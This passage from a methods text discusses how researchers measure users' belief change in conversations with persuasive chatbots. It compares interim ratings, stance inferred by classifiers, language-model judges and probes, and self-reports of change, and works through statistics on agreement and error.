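The timing of the slider could even change the direction of the bias. Suppose Ruth is at 0.5, and the chatbot's argument and her objection are equally strong. If the question makes her update after her objection and again after the chatbot repeats its case with equal force, the recency effect favors the chatbot because its argument came last. If the researcher asks for the final rating after she has typed another objection, the effect favors her side. Consistency pressure could cancel or outweigh the recency effect in either case.

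Researchers therefore can't assume which way interim questions will shift beliefs in an AI conversation, and no fixed correction can remove the shift. Suppose one study finds that interim ratings leave final beliefs 5 points too low, so researchers add 5 points to every rating in the next study. If the questions in that study push beliefs 5 points too high, someone who would have finished at 50 finishes at 55, and the correction raises the recorded rating to 60.

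## Inferring stance from what the user writes

Interim questions might disturb a user's belief, so researchers can instead estimate the user's position from the replies the user types anyway. Ideally, this would produce the kind of series that Moore and colleagues obtained by asking after every message, but replies contain only what the user chose to write.

*Expressed stance* is the position a person's words take for or against a proposition, whatever the person believes. *Inferred stance* is an estimate of the expressed stance that a classifier or a language model makes from the text. Let $b_t$ be the user's belief at turn $t$, $x_t$ the expressed stance and $\hat{x}_t$ the inferred stance, all on the same scale. Then

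$$\hat{x}_t - b_t = (\hat{x}_t - x_t) + (x_t - b_t).$$

The first bracket is *reading error*, such as when the classifier overlooks a "not". The second is the gap between what the user writes and what they believe. A better classifier reduces reading error but not this gap.

### Replies that are easy to misread

Suppose four users are discussing the high street with the chatbot.

| Reply | User's belief | Expressed stance | Likely mistake |
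|---|---|---|---|
| Polite agreement: "Yes, I suppose you're right." | 30, as before | For the closure | Treating it as a change of mind |
| Devil's advocacy: "But wouldn't the shops lose everyone who drives in?" | 80 | Against the closure | Treating the user as an opponent |
| Clarifying question: "How many disabled spaces would there be?" | Could be 30 or 70 | None | Treating it as doubt |
| No stance: "Sorry, that was the door. Go on." | Could be anything | None | Treating the user as undecided |

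Even someone who interpreted the first two replies perfectly would be wrong about the users' beliefs. The last two express no position, but a classifier that has to choose a label will assign them one.

Expressed stance also differs from *sentiment*, the emotional tone of a message. "I hate how fast the cars go past the school" is negative in tone but supports the closure. "I love the high street on a Saturday" is positive but expresses no stance on it.

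*From Traces to Measures* (Simons, Wong and colleagues, 2024) treats taking a stance as a public commitment to a position. Someone can hold a belief without making that commitment. Writing a reply can also create pressure to stay consistent. If Ruth writes that she will never support the closure, she may hesitate to write the opposite ten minutes later, so her words may change later than her belief does. The researcher hasn't caused this, since Ruth would have written the same reply anyway.

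### Three ways to score a reply

The oldest of the three methods is to train a classifier on labelled messages. Researchers collect messages about the proposition, and readers label each one as for or against it. A program turns each message into numbers, such as how often each word occurs, and learns a weight for each word. It adds up the weights of the words in a new message to get a total $z$, and estimates the probability that the message is in favour as

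$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Researchers then test the program on labelled messages that they kept out of the training.

Suppose "safer" has a weight of 1.2, "mother" has a weight of −0.8, and the other words have none. "It would be safer for everyone except my mother" then has a total of 0.4 and a probability of 0.60. "It would be safer for everyone, even my mother" gets the same score. Modern classifiers take word order into account and avoid this mistake, but they still depend on their labelled examples. Simons and colleagues worked with a well-known set of 4,063 tweets about five subjects, including atheism and Hillary Clinton, so a classifier trained on those tweets would have no examples about parking.

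A *language-model judge* doesn't need a labelled training set. The researcher gives a language model the proposition, the conversation up to turn $t$, and a scale with a description of each point, then asks for a score. The researcher repeats this from scratch for each turn so that earlier scores can't influence later ones. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to judge 6,232 statements from online discussions of policies such as a wealth tax. GPT-4o scored each statement 0 for opposition, 1 for neutrality or 2 for support, and its prompt included six worked examples for each policy.

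Because a judge's score depends on how the researcher words the request, Simons and colleagues recommend averaging over several prompts and checking that the prompts give consistent scores before comparing those scores with anything else. In their test, they had GPT-3.5 rate how certain, important and morally charged the attitudes behind the tweets were, using 19 prompts adapted from psychological questionnaires. After they dropped the prompts that didn't fit, the scores from the rest agreed well.

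Although the prompts agreed with each other, they may have measured something closer to approval than to the strength of an attitude. People who take a side should tend to hold stronger attitudes than people who take none, so supportive and opposing tweets should both have scored higher than tweets with no stance. Supportive tweets did, but opposing tweets scored lower than those with no stance, though only their difference in importance was statistically significant.

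The third method uses a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained on a language model's *activations*, the lists of numbers that each layer produces for each word or part of a word. The researcher runs labelled conversations through the model, records the activations from one layer, and learns a weight for each number in the list. For two labels, the formula for $p$ is the same as before, with activations in place of word counts. Because the activations for "safer" also depend on the words before it, the probe can distinguish "safer" from "no safer".

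A probe takes little compute to run once the activations exist, so researchers can get a score after every message or even every word. But the activations come from a model processing the transcript, not from the user, so a probe can't detect a doubt that didn't affect what the user wrote.

### What the judge should see

The judge should score each message without seeing later turns. Suppose Ruth asks about disabled parking after the second message and says after the fourth that she would vote for the closure. A judge with the whole transcript might score her question as the start of her change of mind. If she had ended up opposed, it might have scored the same question as resistance. In both cases the outcome would influence the earlier scores, so their trajectory would no longer be evidence of when she changed her mind.

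Showing the judge the persuader's instructions can also bias its ratings. A judge that has read "argue for the closure" may interpret ambiguous replies as a shift toward supporting the closure. Two chatbots with different instructions could then appear to have different effects on users who wrote identical replies.

The persuader's messages are harder to leave out, because a reply such as "Yes, exactly" can't be interpreted without them. But they can also affect the score independently of what the user writes. *Revising Context, Shifting Simulated Stance* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,821 Reddit conversations about the AI models DeepSeek, Claude and Llama. GPT-5.2 predicted one user's stance from each conversation with that user's last message removed. Another model then rewrote only the last message from somebody else, and GPT-5.2 predicted the stance again.

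When the rewritten message contained extra arguments in favour of the AI model under discussion, the average predicted stance rose from 0.18 to 0.26 on a scale from −1 to 1. A paraphrase with no new arguments made almost no difference. The user's words were the same throughout. GPT-5.2 was following its prompt, which told it to consider how the arguments might influence the user. But in a persuasion study, a judge that did this would credit arguments with changing the user's stance because they looked persuasive.

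Such guesses can be poor. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested eight models on posts from a Reddit forum where members invite others to challenge their views and acknowledge replies that change them. The models read a post and one reply, but not the poster's response, and judged whether the reply had changed the poster's view. According to the posters, half of the 6,032 replies had. The models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

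The wording of the task also changed which mistakes the model made. When Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite played the poster, it reported a change of view for about 75% of the replies that hadn't produced one. When it acted as an outside observer, that figure fell to about 17%, but it now missed 76% of the real changes.

The judge should therefore see the user's reply and be told to score only what the user wrote. Zhang and colleagues used such a prompt to label their original conversations. A researcher can test whether the instruction works by strengthening the persuader's argument without changing the reply. If the reply makes sense by itself, its score should hardly change.

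### Turns that carry no evidence

Suppose Ruth opposes the closure in her first reply, then asks how many disabled spaces there would be, then apologises for having to answer the door, and finally writes that she would vote for the closure. On a scale from −1 (against) to 1 (for), three ways of handling the two middle replies each give a different trajectory.

| Rule for a reply with no stance | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Reply 4 | When Ruth seems to change |
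|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score it as neutral | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Partly by reply 2, partly by reply 4 |
| Repeat the last score | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | Only after the fourth message |
| Leave it blank | −1 | – | – | 1 | At some point after reply 1 |

Only leaving the score blank is accurate. The neutral score treats a question about parking as evidence of persuasion, and the repeated score attributes a change to the fourth message that the second may have caused. It is easy to adopt the neutral rule by accident. Zhang and colleagues used a prediction prompt in which they instructed the model to answer "neutral" if there was too little evidence of a change. In a check by Goyal and colleagues, human raters had a single label for statements that were neutral, unclear or mixed.

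Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Think Thrice Before You Speak*, use a more careful version of the repeated score. Their annotators list the positive and negative points a person makes about the persuader's goal, and keep each objection on the list until it is resolved. So Ruth's worry about her mother would still count while she was answering the door. But annotators treat an objection as resolved once the dialogue has addressed or softened it, so a chatbot's answer about parking might count as resolving an objection even if Ruth never accepted the answer.

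Leaving a turn blank when the user expresses no position can bias the results if users stop expressing positions for reasons connected to their beliefs. Users who are wavering may ask more questions, and users who have lost interest may write "ok". The remaining turns would then overrepresent users who are sure of their view.

### A probe on charity conversations

The most detailed attempt to follow persuasion with probes is by Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*. They had GPT-4o write conversations in which one speaker tries to persuade another, about 100 in which the attempt works and 100 in which it fails. They ran these through Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, and trained a probe on the activations from one of its later layers. The probe then scored new conversations after the first message, after the first two, and so on. (These researchers count each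 message as a turn.)

They tested it on two collections. In the first, people recruited online tried to persuade one another to donate part of their pay for the task to Save the Children. These conversations averaged 20 messages, and the researchers counted one as persuasive if the person donated. The second, DailyPersuasion, contains conversations between GPT-powered speakers, typically about 10 messages long. A GPT-4 model labelled the outcomes.

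The researchers measured performance by the *area under the ROC curve*, which is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen persuasive conversation higher than a randomly chosen unpersuasive one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

In the charity conversations, the probe did best around the middle, after messages 8, 10 and 12. In the synthetic conversations, it did badly until the last one or two turns and reached a perfect score of 1 at the second-to-last message. Asking Llama directly whether the person had been persuaded worked best at nearly the same points.

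The difference reflects how the conversations run. The charity conversations begin with small talk, the person usually announces a decision halfway through, and the rest is arrangements and goodbyes. Those later messages diluted the evidence in the earlier ones, so the probe did worse with the whole transcript than with the first half. The GPT-written characters stay sceptical until the end and then give in.

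Individual conversations show the same strength and weakness. In one, the probe's persuasion score dropped sharply when a person refused to donate, writing "I just can't see doing that." A few messages later, the two speakers' friendly goodbyes, such as "Have a nice day!", sent the score sharply back up, although the person hadn't reconsidered.

The researchers also trained probes for personality traits, and the one for agreeableness made a similar error. Its score fell when a person asked for information so they could look into the charity, but that person offered 50 cents four messages later.

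The probe can show only a limited amount about belief, mainly because its label records whether a person donated and not what they believed at any turn. One donor said they wanted to help such children "as much as possible" before the persuader had named the charity. Another offered money in their first reply. Both count as persuaded, although neither conversation shows much sign of change. Someone else refused because money was tight at home, but they may still have thought well of the charity.

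Each partial conversation is also labeled with the final outcome, as in the training data for Hackenburg and colleagues' scoring model. The peak at messages 8 to 12 therefore shows when the text best predicts a donation, which may not be when the person decided to donate. A person may have decided at message 6 and mentioned it at message 10, or may have been willing from the start and had no reason to say so until somebody asked.

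Another weakness of the test set is that the researchers had GPT-4.1 write extra failed conversations to balance the originals, most of which succeeded. If donors wrote their own messages and GPT-4.1 wrote many of the refusals, the probe could separate the two groups partly by writing style.

### What agreement between readers shows

Researchers usually validate an inferred stance by comparing it with the labels of human readers. Goyal and colleagues had four graduate students independently label 40 of the statements that GPT-4o had scored. They measured the students' agreement with one another using *Krippendorff's alpha*,

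$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement observed and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. It is 1 when readers always agree and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. The students' alpha was 0.558, with an interval from 0.370 to 0.706, so they disagreed a little under half as much as chance would predict. All four gave the same label to only 15 of the 40 statements.

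To test GPT-4o, the researchers set aside one student at a time, averaged the labels of the other three, and checked whether GPT-4o's label or that student's was closer to the average. Across 160 comparisons, GPT-4o was closer in 36, the student was closer in 10, and they tied in 114, so GPT-4o did at least as well as the student 94% of the time.

Most of that 94% consists of ties, and matching one student is a modest standard because the students often disagreed. Still, GPT-4o seems to read these statements at least as well as a typical careful person. That accuracy was enough for Goyal and colleagues, who averaged about 14 statements at a time to describe a group's discussion of one policy. But a belief trajectory relies on a single reply at each turn, so one misreading can look like a change of mind.

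These comparisons test only reading error. If Ruth writes "Yes, I suppose you're right" while her belief is still at 30, four readers and a language model may all label it as support. Alpha would then be 1, even though every label was wrong about her belief. Simons and colleagues note more generally that human ratings are another imperfect indicator of a hidden attitude, so a model that reproduced them exactly would also reproduce their mistakes. To learn how far users' words differ from their beliefs, researchers need studies that include both the text and the users' own ratings.

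Recent attempts to infer beliefs directly have the same limitation. *DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 language models on conversations between people, including the charity conversations. Given part of a conversation, a model had to pick the best of four descriptions of a speaker's belief, desire, intention, emotion, knowledge or trust. Most models chose correctly at least 80% of the time. But GPT-4o had written the options, and outside readers, not the speakers, had checked the answers. The readers agreed closely, partly because a description of a speaker's state of mind is easy to check against the text it came from.

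The researchers also gave the models only the descriptions and asked which of four continuations came next in the conversation. Most models did no better than chance, although Google's Gemini 3 Pro got about 83% right. One human expert correctly answered all 20 questions in a sample, so the descriptions contained useful information. A model can therefore be good at choosing a description that fits the text and still be poor at predicting what the speaker will do.

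Ma and colleagues set a harder task, in which a model has to write out the person's beliefs after each reply as well as classify their attitude as unwilling, hesitant or willing. GPT-5 classified 71.6% of attitudes correctly but scored only 21.8% on beliefs. An answer on beliefs gets full marks if it matches both the direction and the reasons, and half marks if it matches only the direction, so a model that got every direction right and every reason wrong would score 50%.

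A much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, scored 72.8% on attitudes and 54.6% on beliefs when the researchers gave it similar conversations with their labels. The examples may have helped it understand people, but they may also have taught it the annotators' conventions, such as keeping an unresolved objection on the list. A language model drafted those labels and human annotators corrected them, but nobody asked the people being persuaded what they thought.

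### When real changes are rare

Even a classifier with a low error rate can be misleading about when beliefs changed. Suppose 10% of turns contain a change of belief, and a classifier correctly labels 90% of the turns with a change and 90% of the turns without one.

| Out of 1,000 turns | Classifier reports a change | Classifier reports no change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real change | 90 | 10 | 100 |
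| No change | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

The classifier reports 180 changes, and half of them never happened. It makes mistakes on only a tenth of the turns without a change, but there are nine times as many of those turns. In general, the share of reported changes that are real is

$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1 - \pi) f},$$

where $\pi$ is the share of turns with a real change, $s$ is the share of real changes that the classifier detects, and $f$ is the share of unchanged turns that it wrongly reports. If half of all turns contained a change, 90% of the reports would be real. If only 2% did, the figure would be about 16%.

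Researchers often test classifiers on balanced data, which hides this problem. Chen and colleagues used equal numbers of successful and unsuccessful replies, which is a sensible way to compare models. But if Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite had the same error rates in a conversation where 10% of turns contained a change, it would report 761 changes per 1,000 turns when playing the user, of which 84 would be real. As an observer, it would report 178, of which 24 would be real. About 11% of the reported changes would be real in the first case and 13% in the second, only slightly above the 10% expected from picking turns at random.

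Overall accuracy can be equally misleading. In the 1,000 turns above, a program that never reported a change would also be right 90% of the time. Jaipersaud and colleagues found the opposite problem in one of their probes, which was trained on single messages and labelled most replies as persuaded. It correctly classified 97% of the synthetic conversations, most of which ended in persuasion, but only 68% of individual replies.

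Researchers can require stronger evidence before counting a change. If a stricter threshold detected 60% of real changes and wrongly reported 1% of unchanged turns, 60 of the classifier's 69 reported changes would be real. The classifier would miss 40 real changes, probably including many of the small shifts that make up a gradual change like Ruth's. A sample of users' own ratings can help correct the total number of changes, but it can't identify which reported changes are false.

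False reports also aren't spread evenly across a conversation. If a classifier mistakes friendly goodbyes for persuasion, its errors will cluster in the last few turns. Averaging over thousands of conversations would then produce a clear rise in measured persuasion at the end, even if nobody's belief had changed.

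## Whether self-reports and inferred stance agree

If the stance inferred from a user's replies matched the user's own ratings, researchers could leave out the interim questions and lose little. To find out, they need to collect conversations that contain both measures and decide what counts as a match.

### Three levels of agreement

The two measures agree on *position* if people who rate the closure highly also write in favour of it. They agree on *change* if the people whose ratings rise are also those whose replies become more favourable, by similar amounts. They agree on *timing* if both show the change at the same turn. To track a belief trajectory with text instead of ratings, a researcher needs agreement on timing.

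Self-reports and inferred stance may agree on a user's position but disagree on how it changed. Suppose four more residents talk to the chatbot about the high street, and a language-model judge scores their first and last replies from 0 to 100.

| Resident | Rating before | Rating after | First reply | Last reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 10 | 10 | 8 | 14 |
| Ben | 35 | 41 | 38 | 36 |
| Carla | 60 | 60 | 57 | 63 |
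| Dev | 85 | 91 | 88 | 86 |

Every text score is within 5 points of the matching rating, and the average changes are close, at 3 points for the ratings and 2 for the text. But according to the ratings, the chatbot persuaded Ben and Dev and had no effect on Anna and Carla. According to the text, it persuaded Anna and Carla, while Ben and Dev moved slightly away from its position.

The same thing happens in larger groups whenever people differ from one another much more than they change. Let $r$ be a person's rating, $\hat{x}$ the inferred stance at the same moment and $b$ the belief, so that $r = b + e$ and $\hat{x} = b + u$, where $e$ is the rating error and $u$ is the text error. The text error combines the judge's reading error with the gap between what people write and what they believe. Suppose the standard deviations are 30 points for beliefs across people, 5 for changes in belief, 5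 for rating errors and 10 for text errors. Suppose also that the errors are independent of beliefs, of each other and across moments.

A correlation is the *covariance* of two measures, which is how much they vary together, divided by the product of their standard deviations. Belief is the only thing that $r$ and $\hat{x}$ share, so their covariance is the variance of belief, $30^2$. The variances of independent parts add up, which gives

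$$\text{correlation of positions} = \frac{30^2}{\sqrt{(30^2 + 5^2)(30^2 + 10^2)}} = \frac{900}{\sqrt{925 \times 1000}} \approx 0.94.$$

To get each person's change, the researcher subtracts the first score from the last. The shared part is now only the change in belief, with variance $5^2$. Each change also contains two errors, one from each score, so the error variance doubles:

$$\text{correlation of changes} = \frac{5^2}{\sqrt{(5^2 + 2 \times 5^2)(5^2 + 2 \times 10^2)}} = \frac{25}{\sqrt{75 \times 225}} \approx 0.19.$$

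The 0.94 agreement does not show that text can stand in for ratings, because nearly all of it came from differences between people, which subtraction removes.

A better judge might not raise the correlation of changes much. If the text error of 10 came from a reading error of 6 and a gap of 8 between what users write and what they believe ($6^2 + 8^2 = 10^2$), a judge that read every reply perfectly would raise the correlation only to 0.23. Larger changes in belief would help far more, giving a correlation of 0.77 if their standard deviation were 20 points instead of 5. Errors that stay the same throughout a conversation cancel out, as a constant bias in ratings does.

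Getting self-reports and inferred stance to agree on when a belief changed is even harder. Ruth's ratings rose by 7 or 8 points after each of the four messages. If her replies opposed the closure until the fourth message and then supported it, the stance inferred from them could change by the same total, but all at the end.

The percentage of turns on which the two measures agree is a poor guide to whether they agree on timing, because most turns may contain no change. If each measure shows a change in one turn out of ten and the two are unrelated, they will still agree on 82% of turns, nearly always because neither shows a change. *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for chance agreement in much the same way as Krippendorff's alpha, is 0 in this example. Counting near misses as matches also raises chance agreement. If each measure places a change at random in one of four turns, the two match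 exactly 25% of the time but fall within one turn of each other 62.5% of the time.

### Tweets and survey answers

In *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys*, Joseph, Shugars and colleagues (2021) compared 1,129 Americans' tweets about Donald Trump, face masks, lockdowns and COVID-19 vaccines with the same people's survey answers. Five of the researchers read the tweets themselves and judged whether each writer was for, against or neutral, so any disagreement with the surveys can't be due to classifier error.

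Excluding people whose survey answers counted as neutral, over 90% of the people whose tweets seemed to oppose vaccines also opposed them in the survey, and the same was true of masks and lockdowns. But about 30% of the people whose tweets seemed to favour vaccines or masks opposed them in the survey.

That 30% partly reflects how the researchers chose the tweets. They tried to sample equally from supporters, opponents and neutral people, although 43% of these respondents favoured the vaccine and only 14% opposed it. If the sample had equal numbers of supporters and opponents, the 30% would fall to about 12% in a group with the real proportions, assuming the same rate of misreading.

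The readers almost never recognised people who were neutral in the survey. Joseph and colleagues suggest that people tweet about a subject once they have made up their minds, whereas surveys also include people who are still deciding. If so, tweets are a poor source for studying how individuals change their opinions. The survey scoring may also have contributed. Someone who gave each of four lockdown measures 3 out of 4 for approval counted as neutral, as did someone "somewhat likely" to get vaccinated. A reader who took either person for a supporter would have been marked wrong.

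Many people also tweeted months after answering the survey. Some who had been reluctant to get a vaccine later tweeted about having one. To see whether time could explain all the disagreement, the researchers compared pairs of surveys the same person had answered at different times. Two surveys agreed much more often than a tweet and a survey equally far apart in time, so something besides changing opinions must have made the tweets and surveys disagree.

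This check is also useful for chatbot studies. Even two ratings of the same belief don't agree perfectly, so an inferred stance should be judged by how much less it agrees with a rating than a second rating does. If two ratings of the closure a minute apart correlate at 0.90, we shouldn't expect an inferred stance to correlate with either of them at 0.99.

A chat avoids some of the problems with tweets. The user has to write something to keep the conversation going, so undecided people produce text too. The researcher can also collect a rating within a minute of the reply. But the user is answering someone who argues back, which may affect what they are willing to write.

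### Public posts and private ratings

Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *DEBATE*, collected text and ratings from 2,788 Americans in 697 groups of four. The members of each group discussed one of 107 statements, such as "Angels are real," with one another rather than with an AI.

Participants first rated the statement privately on a six-point scale, from "certainly disagree" to "certainly agree", and explained their answer. Then, in each of three rounds, they wrote a short post for another member of the group to read and chatted with that person for four minutes. After the third chat, they privately rated the statement again. A language model, GPT-5 mini, scored the posts on the same six-point scale. Its scores agreed with human labels about 90% of the time, and agreement between two people who independently labelled a separate sample had a kappa of 0.81.

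The researchers wanted to know whether language models could imitate these discussions, so they mostly compared whole groups. Public and private opinions changed by similar amounts. In one set of test groups, the standard deviation of opinions within a group fell by 0.085 points in the posts and 0.096 in the private ratings.

In a closer analysis of 39 groups, the average opinion moved towards disagreement by 0.24 points in the posts and 0.36 in the ratings. A difference in timing is enough to explain the gap. People wrote the third post before the last chat and gave the second rating after it, so the posts cover the effect of two chats and the ratings cover three. If each chat moved people by 0.12 points, the posts would show a change of 0.24 and the ratings 0.36, even if everyone was equally frank in both. The exact fit may be a coincidence in such a small set of groups, and people may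 still have admitted more change in private than in public.

Chuang and colleagues also fitted a simple model in which people move a fixed fraction of the way towards their first partner's position in each round. The best fit was about 14% for posts and 8% for private ratings. People may concede more in public, perhaps out of politeness, but errors in scoring the posts could also produce this difference. If GPT-5 mini scores someone's first post as a 6 when they meant a 4, their next post will probably get a lower score. Most partners are also below 6, so the lower score would look like a move towards the partner.

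None of these figures shows whether the people whose posts changed were the people whose ratings changed. The average change for Anna, Ben, Carla and Dev was similar on both measures, although the measures differed for each person. Chuang and colleagues don't report a comparison within individuals, but they have published the data, so other researchers could make one.

The simulated participants are not a substitute for human ones, because they showed a gap between public and private opinion that the human groups didn't. In simulated discussions, Llama-3.1-8B converged about twice as much in its private ratings as in its posts (0.34 against 0.18), while the people converged by about the same amount in both.

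### Ratings and turn-by-turn labels with a chatbot

*Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025) used both kinds of measurement in debates between people and a chatbot. Each of the 266 American participants considered one of 50 questions, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. A control group read a fixed statement opposing their view and could search the web. Two other groups debated GPT-4o, which started on the opposite side, for at least ten minutes. In one of these, GPT-4o also had personal details about the participant.

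Everyone rated their agreement and wrote down their opinion before and after. The researchers converted the nine-point ratings to a five-point scale and calculated how much each person changed, regardless of direction.

| Group | People analysed | Average absolute change in rating |
|---|---|---|
| Read a statement | 83 | 0.75 |
| Debated GPT-4o | 84 | 0.87 |
| Debated GPT-4o with personal details | 82 | 0.93 |

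Neither chat group differed significantly from the control group. Absolute change is also hard to interpret, because random errors in either direction add to the average instead of cancelling out. The control group's 0.75 may therefore include a lot of random error, and the 0.87 doesn't show how far, if at all, people moved towards GPT-4o's side.

To infer stance from the text, Jiang and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 each pair of consecutive messages from a participant, with GPT-4o's reply in between. GPT-4.1 labelled the second message as agreeing with the proposition more than the first, agreeing less, or showing no change. The participant's written opinions from before and after the debate counted as their first and last messages.

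Researchers checked GPT-4.1's labels in 25 conversations and judged 90.2% of them correct overall, and 90.3% correct for the participants' turns. The conversations averaged nearly ten participant turns, so GPT-4.1 mislabeled about one per conversation. Its accuracy is hard to judge without knowing how often the correct label was "no change".

The share of turns that GPT-4.1 labelled as a change fell by about 1.6 percentage points per turn as the debates went on. The researchers plot this share without giving an overall figure, but another analysis suggests that labelled changes were common in some conversations. Among the 73 people, out of 166 in the two chat groups, who reported a different opinion afterwards, GPT-4.1 labelled a change after 50% of the messages in which GPT-4o used a logical argument and 45% of those in which it asked for the person's thoughts, two of its most common strategies.

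Jiang and colleagues suggest that people reconsidered their views during the debate and often returned to where they had started. Two ratings couldn't show this, so the labels might reflect real changes that the ratings missed. But GPT-4.1 may have counted polite concessions as changes. It also had access to the final written opinion while labelling earlier messages, which may have biased its labels.

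Participants could also mark GPT-4o's messages as persuasive, which allows a rough comparison with inferred stance for single messages. They most often marked messages that used personal stories (50%), whereas GPT-4.1 most often detected a change in stance after questions about organisations or sources (83%). GPT-4o's most effective strategy therefore differs between the two measures, although some strategies were too rare for a firm ranking. One participant marked a message as persuasive and then argued for their original view again.

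Jiang and colleagues don't compare each person's labels with that person's ratings. A simple way to do this would be to subtract the number of "agree less" labels from the number of "agree more" labels and test whether the result predicts the change in rating. This would test whether the labels and ratings agree on how a person's view changed, but not on when it changed, because nobody gave a rating during the debate.

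The study did compare text with self-ratings for the chatbot, GPT-4o. After each debate, GPT-4o rated its own position from 1 to 5 and wrote an argument for it. Two people and GPT-4.1 then read 50 of these arguments and rated the position each one expressed. GPT-4o's own rating matched the majority rating for 66% of the arguments. The two people's ratings had a kappa of only 0.66, so some mismatches were probably due to raters misreading the arguments. The comparison tested GPT-4o's position after a debate, not how much it had changed, and a person's self-ratings may match their words better or worse than a model's do.

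### When the two measures disagree

Suppose Ruth rates the closure at 30 before and after the conversation, but her replies change from opposition to support. One reason to trust the rating is that only Ruth knows what she thinks. The rating would be right and her replies misleading if she agreed with the chatbot just to end the argument, or hid her real view because she knew someone would keep the transcript.

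But Ruth may really have changed her mind and repeated the 30 to avoid seeming easily led. The rating can also overstate a change. If her replies oppose the closure throughout while her rating rises to 60, she may have guessed that the researchers wanted a change and raised her rating to please them. A secret ballot could help show which measure was right.

It would be less helpful for Owen, who has just moved to the town. He writes in favour of the closure while thinking about children crossing the road, then rates it at 40 while thinking about where he will park. Both answers are sincere, and on another day he might give different ones. Political scientists have long disagreed about whether such instability means that people lack settled opinions or that survey questions measure them badly. If Owen has no settled opinion, the mismatch between his writing and his rating accurately reflects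 that, and neither measure needs correcting.

Self-reports and inferred stance may also cover different things. Ruth's reply about disabled parking concerns one objection, while her rating reflects everything she knows about the closure. She could drop that objection in her reply and still rate the plan at 30 because she worries about the shops.

Agreement also doesn't prove that both measures are right, since they can share an error. In the earlier calculation, a real change in belief with a standard deviation of 5 points produced a correlation of 0.19 between changes in rating and changes in text. Suppose instead that nobody's belief changes, but some people become more eager to please during the conversation and others less. If this shifts each person's rating and text by the same amount, again with a standard deviation of 5 points, the correlation is still 0.19. A shared error of this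 kind is quite likely on a proposition such as "I should visit my mother more often", where one answer is socially approved.

### Asking people how much they have changed

A researcher might ask Ruth, "How much did the chatbot change your mind?" to settle the matter. Jiang and colleagues asked a similar question in their final survey. Graham and Coppock (2021) show in *Asking About Attitude Change* that answers to such questions can be badly wrong.

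In one experiment, Americans read about Tony Cornish, a former Republican state legislator from Minnesota who was little known outside his district. They read that a Democratic colleague had accused him of making inappropriate sexual comments. The researchers asked whether the accusation made them more or less likely to support him. 87% of Democrats answered "less likely", and 57% of Republicans answered that it made no difference.

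Other participants read the description with or without the accusation, at random, and rated their support on a seven-point scale. The accusation lowered Republicans' support by about 2 points and had almost no effect on Democrats' support, which is nearly the reverse of what people had reported. In this example of response substitution, Democrats presumably used the question to express that they were unlikely to support Cornish anyway, while Republicans seem to have used it to express support for him despite the accusation.

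To test that explanation, Graham and Coppock let some people rate their support before answering the question about change. Across nine topics, this reduced the share who reported any change by 10 percentage points. Once people had stated their opinion, they had less need to express it through the second question.

Graham and Coppock recommend asking people for their current opinion and then what it would have been without the information. For Cornish, this *counterfactual format* showed average changes of −0.5 points among Democrats and −1.1 among Republicans. It correctly showed a larger effect on Republicans, but it exaggerated the effect on Democrats and found only about half the effect on Republicans. *Errata On Graham and Coppock (2021), Public Opinion Quarterly 85(1)* lists four corrections to the paper. None of them changes its conclusion that questions about change get the direction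 of an effect wrong far more often than the counterfactual format does.

Memory can cause the opposite mistake. Graham and Coppock cite studies that followed participants over time and found that people tend to remember their past attitudes as closer to their present ones than they were. If Ruth finishes at 60 and remembers starting at 50, she will report a change of 10 points when the real change was 30.

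Users also describe changes in their views without being asked, and even explicit descriptions can be misleading. Someone who supported the closure from the start might write "You've really changed my mind about this" to show agreement, just as the Democrats answered "less likely" to show disapproval. A language-model judge should therefore score the position in each reply and compare the scores, giving less weight to what users say about how much their views have changed.

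### When ratings change the text

A researcher needs a rating and a reply at every turn to test whether text can show when a belief changes. PersuasionTrace could provide such pairs, since its participants rated their belief after every message. But if giving ratings changes what participants write, a classifier may match the ratings well in those conversations and do much worse in ordinary ones, where researchers hope to use it.

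Suppose Ruth enters 45 and then types her reply. Having just chosen a number, she may write something that fits it. In the earlier calculation, changes in text and changes in ratings correlated at 0.19. Now suppose that entering a rating pulls the stance in the next reply halfway towards that rating. The reply then has only half of its original text error, but it also takes on half of the rating error. The two measures share that rating error as well as the change in belief, so their covariance rises from 25 to 50, and the correlation becomes

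$$\frac{5^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(2 \times 5^2)}{\sqrt{(5^2 + 2 \times 5^2)\left(5^2 + \tfrac{1}{4}(2 \times 10^2) + \tfrac{1}{4}(2 \times 5^2)\right)}} = \frac{50}{\sqrt{75 \times 87.5}} \approx 0.62.$$

A researcher would report a correlation of 0.62 between self-reported ratings and the stance inferred from text, and might then use the text to infer stance in conversations without ratings. In those conversations, changes in the inferred stance would correlate with changes in a person's ratings at only 0.19.

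Asking people for ratings only before and after the conversation reduces this problem but may not remove it. In DEBATE, participants rated the statement and explained their view before writing their first post, so the post may match the rating partly because they had just worked out what to say.

Giving ratings may also change the belief itself, and comparing the ratings with the text can't reveal this. Suppose, as before, that an interim question leaves Daniel at 70 when he would otherwise have finished at 60. At the end, he rates the closure at 70, and his last reply reflects that belief, so a perfect classifier also scores it at 70. The two measures agree, but both are 10 points above the belief he would have had without the question.

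## Study designs that measure or limit the disturbance

Researchers can measure how much interim questions disturb a group's beliefs by randomly assigning people to have the conversation with or without the questions, then comparing the groups' average final beliefs. This doesn't show how much the questions changed any one person's belief, because nobody can have the same conversation for the first time twice. If a user answers a question after every message and finishes with a belief rating of 70, no measurement can show that the rating would otherwise have been 60.

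### Asking half the participants

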